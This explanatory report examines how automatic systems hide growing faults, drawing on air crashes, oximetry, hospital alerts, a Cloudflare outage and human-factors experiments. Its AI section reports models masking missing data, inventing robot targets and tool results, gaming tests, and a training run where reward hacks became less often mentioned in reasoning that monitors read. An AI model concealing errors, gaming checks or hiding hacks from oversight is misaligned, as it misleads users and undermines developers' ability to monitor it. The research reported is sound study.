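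Almost 36 years later, another autopilot reached its limit, with a far worse outcome. Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737, took off from Jakarta on 9 January 2021 with 62 people on board. As the aircraft climbed towards 11,000 feet, the autothrottle began to reduce engine power. The left thrust lever moved back, but friction in a control cable held the right lever at climb power. The aircraft was turning right, and the uneven thrust rolled it to the left. The autopilot countered the roll with the wing controls until they could go no further.

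The aircraft took 68 seconds to roll from a 20-degree right bank to level, then rolled more than eight times as fast, reaching a 37-degree left bank in 15 seconds. The pilots had a checklist to complete and new altitude instructions to follow, and apparently noticed nothing until a bank alarm sounded. The autopilot was still holding the control wheel to the right, and the captain probably concluded from this that the aircraft had banked too far right. The captain turned the wheel left and disconnected the autopilot, which removed the correction and added to the roll. The aircraft hit the sea 23 seconds after it began to descend, killing everyone on board.

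The 747's crew did not notice the position of the control wheel, but it probably misled the 737's captain. A wheel turned to the right could mean that the aircraft was turning right or that the autopilot was resisting a roll to the left. Showing pilots how much the automation is correcting therefore helps only if they can also see what it is correcting for. The evidence for what the captain was thinking is indirect. The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash* reports that the cockpit recording did not include the captain's voice and that investigators had difficulty working out what had happened in the cockpit.

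Maintenance logs had recorded 65 unresolved problems with the autothrottle since 2013, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). The airline could still fly the aircraft because pilots can move the thrust levers by hand. Engineers tried three times to repair the autothrottle shortly before the crash. An extract from the preliminary report, posted by Teddy Robinson on a forum for pilots, describes how they cleaned an electrical connector and a switch, ran the autothrottle computer's built-in test and closed the entry when the result was good. The computer's test was unlikely to reveal friction in a cable.

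The aircraft also had a monitor that should have disengaged the autothrottle when the thrust became uneven, but it did not do so in time. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* reports that maintenance staff may have set up the monitor wrongly, or a faulty sensor may have given it the wrong positions for the wing controls. Either would have been a second latent fault that could go unnoticed as long as the thrust stayed even.

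The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, concluded in *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC), en-route, NNW of Jakarta Indonesia, 9 January 2021* (2022) that the loss of control resulted from the pilots' inattention to their primary flight instruments. KNKT officials indicated in AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022) that the pilots could also have watched the engine readings and thrust lever positions more closely. These criticisms are fair, since the levers had moved visibly apart and the attitude indicator showed the bank. Indonesia has since required all airline pilots to train in recovering from such upsets, and Boeing told 737 operators to repeatedly inspect the sensors on the wing controls.

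### Why the available signals did not help

In all four accidents, some sign of the problem was available before the compensation reached its limit. The signs differed in who could see them and in how much time there was to act:

| Accident | Time available | Main signals | Why they did not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 124 | Four years | Maintenance message | Only engineers could see it, and it set no deadline |
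| Royal Majesty | 33 hours | Small letters on the receiver, and a code sent to the autopilot | Officers overlooked the letters, and the autopilot did not read the code |
| China Airlines 006 | Less than four minutes | Control wheel turned to its limit | The captain did not normally check the wheel |
| Sriwijaya Air 182 | Years of log entries, then about 83 seconds | Repeated fault reports, then uneven thrust levers | Repairs missed the cause, and the pilots apparently did not notice the levers |

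The time available largely determines who can use a signal. The pilots of the 777 could not have repaired an accelerometer in flight, and an alarm about it would only have distracted them. It would have been enough to notify an engineer and set a deadline for the repair. When a Boeing 747 or 737 has uneven thrust, engineers cannot act in time, so the pilots need a warning before the autopilot reaches its limit. In the 747, the autopilot's correction rose from 7 degrees to its maximum in 73 seconds. A warning at two-thirds of the maximum would have given the captain well over a minute and a half before the aircraft banked 64 degrees.

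The officers on watch on the Royal Majesty needed an alarm they could not miss. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the International Chamber of Shipping, recommended critical alarms that sound until someone silences them and systems that compare positions from several independent receivers. The alarm limit for such a comparison has to allow for normal differences between receivers. Near Bermuda, the ship's officers expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to be up to a nautical mile apart, so a 200-metre limit there would have produced constant false alarms. But even a limit of two nautical miles would have revealed the 17-mile error well before the ship reached the shoal.

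A more conspicuous signal might not have prevented all of these accidents. The second officer of the Royal Majesty ignored three sightings by the lookouts, and the captain of the Sriwijaya aircraft responded to a bank alarm by turning the wrong way. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that a continuous alarm would have alerted the ship's officers to the antenna problem soon after they left Bermuda. This is supported by earlier voyages, when the officers had known to change the steering mode after the autopilot's alarm sounded. For Sriwijaya 182, an earlier, specific warning about the uneven thrust would probably have been more useful than a louder alarm at 37 degrees of bank.

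The investigators' criticism of the crews is consistent with compensation having hidden the problem. A captain who checks the attitude indicator every few seconds will catch a roll even if the autopilot has been resisting it. But an aircraft that leans as soon as an engine fails also alerts a captain who is not checking. When the autopilot holds the aircraft level, safety depends on routine checks, and a crew may do one badly after hundreds that found nothing wrong.

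### What four accidents cannot show

Accident reports are poor evidence of how often compensation does harm, because they leave out the cases in which it works. When an autopilot holds an aircraft level until the pilots have dealt with an engine problem, the flight ends normally and leaves at most a logbook entry.

As a made-up example, suppose compensation covers 10,000 faults a year in a fleet of aircraft, and two of them lead to accidents because nobody notices the fault in time. If one fault in 1,000 would have caused an accident without compensation, there would have been ten accidents instead of two. Someone who read only the accident reports would learn about the two accidents that compensation contributed to, but not the eight it prevented.

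The investigations found some cases in which compensation worked. The manufacturer of the 777's sensor unit found four other cases in which two accelerometers had failed in one unit, and none had led to reports of false output. The China Airlines 747 had lost thrust on the same engine twice in the days before the accident, and both flights reached their destinations. Sriwijaya's 737 had flown for years with a troublesome autothrottle. These examples are too few, and their records too incomplete, to calculate a rate, but they show that the same faults usually ended without harm.

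Designers also need to know how silent compensation compares with reported compensation, but the four cases provide little evidence on this. A fair comparison would count both the faults people repaired in time because a system reported them and the false or trivial reports that wasted their attention. The investigators had no reason to collect those numbers.

The designers of the 777 had good reason to want a unit that handled bad data by itself. The ATSB cites an article in Boeing's magazine that counted more than 300 accidents and incidents caused by wrong information on the flight deck between 1988 and 1999. In 1996 alone, two Boeing 757s crashed after blocked air-pressure openings gave their pilots false readings, and 259 people died. Equipment that excludes a bad source and keeps working may have prevented other crashes of this kind, but accident reports would not record them.

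## Cases in medicine, software and AI

Crash investigators can reconstruct a failure in great detail but seldom see the same fault handled in two different ways. Records from hospitals, software companies and AI researchers come closer to allowing that comparison, though the strength of the evidence varies. Some results are measured (researchers counted outcomes under set conditions), others are documented (people with access to the records investigated a real event), and a few are anecdotal.

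### Oxygen and the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Healthy people usually have readings above 95%. Nurses also use the reading as a warning of weak breathing, for example in a patient given morphine after an operation. If the patient is breathing ordinary air and starts to take in less of it, the reading falls and an alarm sounds.

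Weak breathing brings in too little oxygen and leaves too much carbon dioxide behind. Extra oxygen from a mask makes up for the oxygen shortage but doesn't remove the carbon dioxide. The oximeter doesn't measure carbon dioxide, so its reading can stay normal while the patient's breathing gets weaker.

A standard equation shows how large the effect is. At sea level, the pressure of oxygen in the lungs is about 713*F* − *C*/0.8, where *F* is the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas and *C* is the pressure of carbon dioxide, normally about 40. All pressures are in millimetres of mercury. If effective breathing halves and carbon dioxide production stays the same, *C* eventually doubles to 80. Haemoglobin is nearly full at an oxygen pressure of 100 and about 90% full at 60, where many alarms sound.

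| Oxygen in the inhaled gas | Oxygen pressure, normal breathing | Oxygen pressure, breathing halved | Breathing at which the reading falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (ordinary air) | 100 | 50 | 56% of normal |
| 30% | 164 | 114 | 33% of normal |
| 40% | 235 | 185 | 22% of normal |

When the breathing of a patient on 30% oxygen falls by half, the lungs still contain more oxygen than those of a healthy person breathing air. The oximeter therefore gives a normal reading, even though the patient's carbon dioxide has doubled. The excess carbon dioxide causes drowsiness and can weaken breathing further. The oximeter's alarm would already have sounded if the patient were breathing air, but on 30% oxygen it sounds only when breathing has fallen to a third of normal.

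The problem can last as long as the painkiller weakens breathing, which may be hours. A nurse can detect it by counting breaths or noticing that the patient is hard to wake, and a monitor that measures exhaled carbon dioxide can detect it while the oximeter still reads 98%. The oxygen does protect the patient from one danger of weak breathing, and the oximeter reading is correct. But it is a mistake to take a normal reading as evidence of normal breathing, just as it was a mistake for the museum's staff to take a steady temperature as evidence that the heating valve was sound.

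The physiology is textbook knowledge. The table gives calculated values for healthy lungs once carbon dioxide has settled at its new level, so it cannot show how often patients are harmed.

### Alerts that stopped without notice

Hospital software often reminds doctors to order a test or warns them about a drug. When no alert appears, a doctor reasonably assumes that the patient does not need one. But the doctor also sees nothing when the alert is broken, so the fault is hidden even without a backup taking over.

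*Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) examines four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One affected a reminder to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In 2009, the code for amiodarone changed in another system, but the reminder's rule continued to use the old one. Patients already taking the drug still had the old code in their records, so the number of reminders fell gradually. Nobody noticed for more than three years, until the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration.

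A reminder to test children for lead stopped after someone edited its rule by mistake. The other two malfunctions made alerts appear when they should not have. Doctors could see those alerts and complain about them, but they had no visible sign that a reminder was missing.

The four cases are well documented, but they come from one hospital. In a preliminary survey of senior hospital information officers, 93% of those who replied had experienced at least one such malfunction. Officers who had experienced one may have been more likely to reply, and the survey would miss any malfunction that went unnoticed. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an article on the law of flawed clinical software, quotes the team's conclusion that such malfunctions are probably much more common than earlier work had described. The team also judged hospitals' testing, monitoring and feedback inadequate to catch them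 before they reached users.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, from a range of healthcare organisations, involving alerts that depended on how a drug enters the body, for example by mouth or through the skin. Some alerts appeared when they should not have, and others failed to appear. A common cause was a list of routes that included some that do not carry the drug to the whole body.

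A hospital can look for silent failures by counting how often each alert fires. If an alert normally fires at a steady average rate and its firings are independent, the chance of seeing none when *n* are expected is e^(−*n*), which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 3. An alert that normally fires 20 times a week would look suspicious after about a day of silence, but one that normally fires once a month would take three months to look suspicious. The hospital would need another check for its rarest alerts, such as a made-up patient whose record should always set them off.

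Counting reminders only to detect a complete stop would also have missed the early stages of the amiodarone fault. To catch it then, the hospital would have had to compare the number of reminders with the number of patients taking the drug. If the patient count had also used the old code, both numbers would have fallen together and the comparison would not have revealed the fault.

### One bad file and two versions of Cloudflare's software

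Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file disrupted much of the network's traffic. Cloudflare was then moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the two versions responded differently to the fault.

The file provided data to a machine-learning model that gives each request a bot score, which website owners can use to block automated visitors. According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published that day, engineers changed the access permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, and a query that built the file then returned duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, which are traits of a request that help it recognise bots. The software had room for 200, and the faulty file exceeded that limit.

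The new version stopped with an error. The old version showed no error but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so bot-blocking rules treated all of it as coming from bots.

| Software and website | What visitors got | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| New version | An error page | Visitors, website owners, Cloudflare and outside monitors |
| Old version, on a site that blocked bots | A block for many real people | Blocked visitors, and owners who investigated the blocks |
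| Old version, on a site that did not use bot scores | The normal website | Nobody, but the wrong score did no harm there |

The errors were easy to see from outside. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025) reports that within minutes of the outage starting, a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services the company monitored were returning errors. The response code also showed that the fault was in a server's processing, not the network connection. Zero scores produced no such errors, so an owner whose site suddenly blocked thousands of supposed bots could easily have concluded that the site was under attack and the defences were working.

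Cloudflare's first automated test detected a problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customers' traffic. The company's timeline does not include when engineers discovered the zero scores. Since both versions used the same file, the errors in the new version led to a repair that also helped customers on the old one. If every customer had still been on the old version, the first sign of the problem might have been complaints from people who could not get into a website.

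The errors showed that something was wrong long before engineers could tell what it was. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database produced bad copies. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which engineers took as a sign of an attack. The company's status page, hosted elsewhere, went down by coincidence, which strengthened that suspicion. It took until 13:37 for engineers to be confident that the file was responsible. They stopped distributing it at 14:24 and had a good copy in place everywhere by 14:30.

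Cloudflare's debugging systems automatically added information to each unexpected error, and there were so many errors that this work used up resources and slowed the network's responses. Gabrielson warned of this problem at Amazon, and Cloudflare plans to prevent error reports from overwhelming its systems again.

The old version handled the fault better in some cases. At 13:05 engineers moved two affected services, a data store and a login service, onto it because the fault did less damage there, and errors fell. On the old version, a wrong bot score had no effect on websites that didn't use the scores. The new version stopped instead, so any traffic that passed through the bot-scoring module got an error page, even on those websites.

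Other Cloudflare services show how much the right response depends on what the service does. When the login service failed, users got an error page and nobody reached a protected application through a failed login, which was far better than letting everyone in by default. The email filter temporarily lost a source of data on senders' reputations. It kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers.

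The outage is thoroughly documented and allows a rare comparison between two versions of one system that had the same fault on the same day. The comparison is not an experiment, because Cloudflare did not assign customers to versions at random. The new version clearly gave the stronger warning, but Cloudflare's account does not include how many people each version blocked, so nobody can calculate from it which version did more harm per customer.

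### AI models that fill the gap themselves

In the cases so far, designers or staff had determined, sometimes by accident, what would happen when something was missing. A language model can make up a substitute that nobody planned, for instance when a user asks a coding assistant for something no code can do because the data does not exist.

Jamie Twiss described a small test of several versions of ChatGPT in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. A short program had stopped with an error because it tried to use a column that was missing from a table of data. Twiss gave each version the error ten times and asked for a corrected program without commentary. GPT-4 responded helpfully all ten times, for example by pointing out that the column was probably missing. Each time, GPT-5 made the program run by using each row's number in place of the missing values.

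With the original error, the programmer could see exactly where to look. After GPT-5's change, the program finishes normally and fills a column with meaningless numbers, which may then go into a report or another program. Someone who finds an odd result weeks later has to trace it back to a line that raised no error.

The evidence is anecdotal because one person judged ten attempts per model at a single task. The prompt also ruled out commentary, where a model could most easily have raised the problem, although it could still have put a warning in the code. GPT-5 has since been succeeded by newer models, so the test is weak evidence about today's coding assistants. It does show how an assistant trying to remove an error can instead remove the evidence that data is missing.

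#### Robots and objects that are not there

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, of models that plan robots' actions. The models were given photographs of indoor scenes, each with an instruction that a robot should not carry out as stated. The instruction might refer to an object that was not there, fail to specify which of several blocks to move, or require the robot to tell whether an orange smelled bad when it had no sense of smell.

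The test set contains 6,069 instructions built from 1,250 images. A language model described each scene, fixed rules searched the description for missing or ambiguous objects, and templates turned the results into instructions. A mistake in the description could produce a faulty instruction. Another model judged whether each response abstained or proposed an action. On 200 responses that four people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 97.5% of the time.

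The best of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%, and GPT-5.4 on 12.9%. Models abstained most often when an object was missing. When an instruction could refer to several objects, they almost always picked one, and GPT-5.4 did so in all 420 cases.

The researchers then had a smaller model sort GPT-5.4's failures by what it had done instead of abstaining. Several of the groups show how a plan can conceal a gap:

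| What GPT-5.4 did | Number of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chose one of several possible targets | 964 | Moved the wooden block on the right when the instruction did not say which |
| Treated an uncertain object as confirmed | 702 | Named a particular object and planned to pick it up |
| Invented a target | 430 | Planned to hand over a red card that did not exist |
| Planned a search and assumed it would succeed | 287 | Would scan the desk for a missing note, then pick it up |
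| Invented a physical test | 188 | Would squeeze an object to see if it was soft, with no sense of touch |
| Used a lookalike | 90 | Handed over a toy apple in place of a real one |

On a real robot, some of these failures would be harder to notice than others. If the red card does not exist, the gripper closes on nothing and the task visibly fails. If the robot hands over the toy apple or moves the wrong block, it finishes the task and records no error. Arbitrary choices, the largest group, would often end this way, and only the person who gave the instruction could tell that the robot had guessed.

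Some of the guesses would also do no harm. A person who asks for "the red bowl" when there are two identical ones may be happy with either, and searching a desk for a missing note is sensible. The test counts every such plan as a failure to abstain, so the counts overstate how many plans would have caused trouble. The counts were measured on written plans that no robot carried out, and the sorting into groups is one model's judgment.

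Larger models did not do better. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions abstained on 12.9%, 14.2% and 12.5% of the instructions. Longer reasoning mostly made results worse. GPT-5.4 Mini, the middle-sized version, abstained on 14.2% with no reasoning, 14.8% with a little, 11.6% with a medium amount and 9.8% with the most. The decline was steepest for vague instructions such as "move that over there", where abstention dropped from 17.7% to 5.1%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may help a model construct a plausible workaround when it should recognise that no valid action exists.

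A little reasoning did help with requests that needed an ability the robot lacked. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 25.6% of these without reasoning, 40.9% at the lowest reasoning level and 24.7% at the highest.

The instructions to the models explain much of the result. The standard prompt asked for an "action-oriented" description of how the robot would complete the task and did not mention abstaining. When the researchers added a list of situations in which the robot should abstain, and tested it on a sample of 1,000 instructions, the rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for the Google robot model and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding examples raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. As with the payphone problem in Li and Gu's study, the models could evidently recognise most of the gaps once the prompt told them they could abstain.

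But every instruction in the benchmark called for abstention, so the higher rates may include a tendency to refuse ordinary requests too.

#### Tools that fail or do not exist

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as search engines, databases and programs that run code. If a tool fails, an agent can report the failure, try again or use another tool. It can also make up plausible output for the failed tool. A made-up search result can look just like a real one, and later steps may build on it.

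The evidence on how often this happens is only indirect. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes overconfidence when a model is asked about a command-line tool that does not exist. It also studies models that game long programming tasks, such as making a chart display fast enough to pass a speed test, by satisfying a check without doing the intended work. The study suggests that a general readiness to bluff could cause both behaviours, but adds that they may have another common cause, such as the developer's priorities.

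A question about an invented tool differs from a real tool failing during a task. A direct test of the latter would make an agent's database fail at random times and compare the agent's reports with a record of what the database returned, since the reports may not show that a call failed.

### A training penalty that hid its target

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Reward hacking is easy to find when the model writes about its shortcut.

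*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts, or hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

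If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in hacking terms would then have come from the model writing less about each hack. A developer who tracked those terms would have seen a large improvement, even though total hacks and silent hacks had both increased.

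This case concerns shortcuts, and nothing suggests that the model was unsure of its answers. It is relevant because training removed a warning sign but left the cause in place. If developers penalised a model for writing that it was unsure, it might similarly learn to leave out the doubt without learning to be right more often.

Google measured these changes in a small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, so the penalty probably caused the drop. One pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in another model. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

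Cheating may also have become less common since then. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Testers have to check the models' work as well as what the models write about it to distinguish such an improvement from the kind of change in Google's run.

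## How operators respond to silent compensation

An automatic system that corrects for a growing fault often stops only when it can no longer compensate, so the person who takes over faces the fault at its worst. That person has had little reason to look for trouble and may be out of practice. Psychologists described these problems in the 1980s, and researchers have since tested parts of their account in experiments.

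### Norman's argument about feedback

In 1987 the captain of a three-engined airliner voluntarily reported a fuel leak to NASA. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling even though all three engines were drawing fuel from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the autopilot had been holding the aircraft level despite an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms).

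Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses this case and the China Airlines dive to argue that the problem is equipment that gives the crew too little feedback about what it is doing, not automation itself. Norman compares two imagined flights. In one, the captain hands control to an autopilot, and in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. The captain has stopped flying in both cases. If fuel leaks from one wing, the autopilot turns the wheel a little further and the crew notices only by chance. The first officer, however, would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", which would prompt the captain to look for a cause.

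Norman concedes that the crew had feedback. These autopilots turn the pilots' control wheels, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen the correction growing, but neither a person nor a device drew attention to it. The captain saw the wheel only after the second officer's remark about the fuel had prompted a search. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA flight simulator, where the second officer missed the wheel despite having read the report of the original incident. The participants concluded that the wheel's position was not very noticeable.

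Another of Norman's cases shows that the talkative first officer is an idealisation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain seldom replied to anything. When United Airlines had captains fake a subtle incapacitation in a simulator, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Replacing an autopilot with a person therefore does not guarantee a running commentary. Silence from a human colleague is dangerous too, which supports Norman's claim that automation is not the essential problem.

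Norman's explanation for the silence is that the equipment works without feedback to the crew, so an engineer asked to keep an aircraft level can finish the job without providing any. Norman thought any competent programmer could add a warning about a growing correction, which would have covered both the fuel leak and the China Airlines engine. Faults in other systems, with other symptoms, were harder to cover. Separate alarms for everything would irritate crews as much as inform them, and nobody in 1989 knew how to build equipment that could comment on an unfamiliar problem as a good colleague does. Norman therefore concluded that automation needed to become either less intelligent or more intelligent.

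### Loss of skill and knowledge

An operator who gets a clear warning still has to know how to respond. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains that people who supervise an automatic process gradually lose this ability because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After a long period of monitoring, the formerly skilled operator may overshoot too, and will then struggle to tell whether a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction caused the odd response.

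Knowledge fades similarly, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first supervisors of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience.

An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on whatever the instruments show at that moment.

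Telling the supervisor to pay closer attention does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Keeping a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, copied positions every hour from a screen that also showed the GPS signal was lost.

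Bainbridge saw that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is out of control. She advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and that equipment should monitor the quantities it controls for unusual movements. She also recommends that operators practise regularly, by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by using simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. Bainbridge reasons from studies of skill and attention and reports no new experiment.

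### Decompensation

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call it decompensation when a system runs out of capacity to adapt while disturbances keep mounting. A simple example is the cooling system that hid a growing leak until its cooling capacity reached its limit.

A flight-simulator scenario shows how silent compensation affects the person who takes over. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) programmed the left engine of a small twin-engined aircraft to lose all its power over 60 seconds. If a pilot flying by hand did nothing, the aircraft would bank 45 degrees to the left within 22 seconds. With the autopilot on, the aircraft held its heading while the control column turned steadily to the right, reaching 30 degrees after a minute. The speed kept falling, and the aircraft would go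 into a spin 72 seconds after the engine began to fail.

The autopilot gives the pilot perhaps 50 extra seconds, which helps if the pilot uses them. But a pilot flying by hand would add the correction at about half a degree per second and feel it build up. A pilot who switches off the autopilot after a minute has to supply all 30 degrees of correction at once, in an aircraft that has lost speed, without yet knowing why it is needed.

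Pilots often discover late that their automation has done something unexpected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, draw on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies of airline crews. Pilots described their automation as powerful but sometimes silent. They generally noticed its unexpected actions from the movement of the aircraft rather than from the displays, which could leave too little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without a recent instruction and gave weak feedback, and the crew had gaps in their understanding of it. Woods and Sarter add that most such misunderstandings ended harmlessly, and that missed clues look far more obvious in hindsight.

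One remedy is to measure how much capacity the automation has left. On the China Airlines 747, that would have revealed the growing problem while the aircraft was still almost level. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) bases a handover rule on this kind of measure, which it calls capacity for manoeuvre. In one version, the pilot takes over when the measure reveals an anomaly. In another, a more capable autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts how hard the autopilot works. The tests used a mathematical model of a pilot, so they show that the rule can work if the pilot responds as modelled, but not whether a real pilot would be ready.

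### Missing the failures of dependable automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the best-known experiment on how people supervise automation. Forty people used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a program watched for malfunctions. The program always caught the same share of malfunctions for some participants, while its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the people whose program had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

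Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had earlier reported the experiment with 24 people in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The program monitored four gauges, and 16 times every ten minutes a pointer moved away from its normal position. The program caught 14 of the 16 at high reliability and nine at low reliability. The researchers told participants that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to deal with whatever it missed.

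The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, the group whose program varied caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the program missed, while detection stayed low in the group whose program was steady. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a complete breakdown, and the steady group improved but still did not catch up.

People whose steady program missed seven of 16 malfunctions did not watch it significantly more carefully than people whose program missed two. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference, but the result suggests that people stop checking because the automation is consistent, even if it is not very good.

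In the 1993 paper, people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, and the program's consistency no longer affected detection. They missed failures when they had other work. The pilots of both airliners that rolled out of control were also busy with other tasks.

This is good evidence that people overlook the failures of automation they have come to depend on. It is not evidence about silent compensation in particular, because a red light came on each time the program caught a malfunction and stayed on for the four seconds it took to correct it. When the program missed one, the pointer stayed visibly out of place for up to ten seconds, yet participants with the steady program still missed many of these failures. A design that reports every routine correction may therefore leave its users just as inattentive.

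Real automation also fails far less often than the automation in the experiment. At the experiment's high reliability, the operator had to step in every five minutes on average. If the program had caught 99.9% of the same number of malfunctions, the operator would have had to step in about once every ten hours.

### More automation, harder breakdowns

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A more automated system might, for example, recommend an action as well as give a diagnosis. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, −1 means it always got worse, and 0 means there was no relationship.

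| Measure | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when people had to take over. The trade-off was sharper in experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do, where the correlations were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over, but the −0.90 figure appears to rest on just two experiments. Results for the other measures varied widely between experiments, and the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Most participants were students.

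In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning question how far such results carry over to complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They would prefer to derive design principles from observations in realistic settings. Their objection applies more to the size of the effects than to their direction, and the direction fits what investigators have found after accidents.

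The meta-analysis does not isolate the effect of silence either. As automation takes over more of a task, people usually do less, practise less and see less of what is going on. Any of these could explain why they perform badly when the automation fails, and only the last is the lack of feedback that Norman blamed.

### Noticing a fault that something is correcting

Some experiments test whether people detect a fault sooner when controlling a system or when watching it. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) describes two earlier studies with opposite results. In Young's study, people watching a system took two to five times as long to notice a change in its response as people controlling it. In Ephrath's, people watching an autopilot noticed faults sooner and missed fewer.

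The studies differed in several ways, including how busy the participants were, which Ephrath used to explain much of the result. Wickens and Kessel mention another difference that bears directly on masking. In Young's study, the people watching saw a display controlled by another person, who adapted to the change. In Ephrath's, the autopilot did not adapt. So watching was a disadvantage when the controller corrected for the fault and an advantage when it did not. We would expect this if compensation hides faults, although the studies' other differences could also explain it.

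Wickens and Kessel then ran their own test with five people, who either tracked a moving target or watched an autopilot track it. Sometimes the controls suddenly began responding differently. People noticed the change faster when they were tracking the target themselves, and their detection was only slightly less accurate. Wickens and Kessel attributed the faster detection to people feeling their own hands adjust. Adding a second tracking task made detection worse in both conditions.

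#### Airline pilots in a simulator

Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues designed their scenarios to test masking directly. Twenty professional pilots each flew the engine failure twice, once by hand and once with the autopilot. They also flew two scenarios in which ice gradually built up and pushed the nose upward. With the autopilot on, the control column moved forward to counter this until it could go no further, and the aircraft then stalled. The researchers told the pilots they were evaluating the simulator's realism and asked them to call out anything unusual.

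| Fault | Average time to notice, by hand (seconds) | Average time to notice, on autopilot (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Ice | 69.8 | 77.7 |

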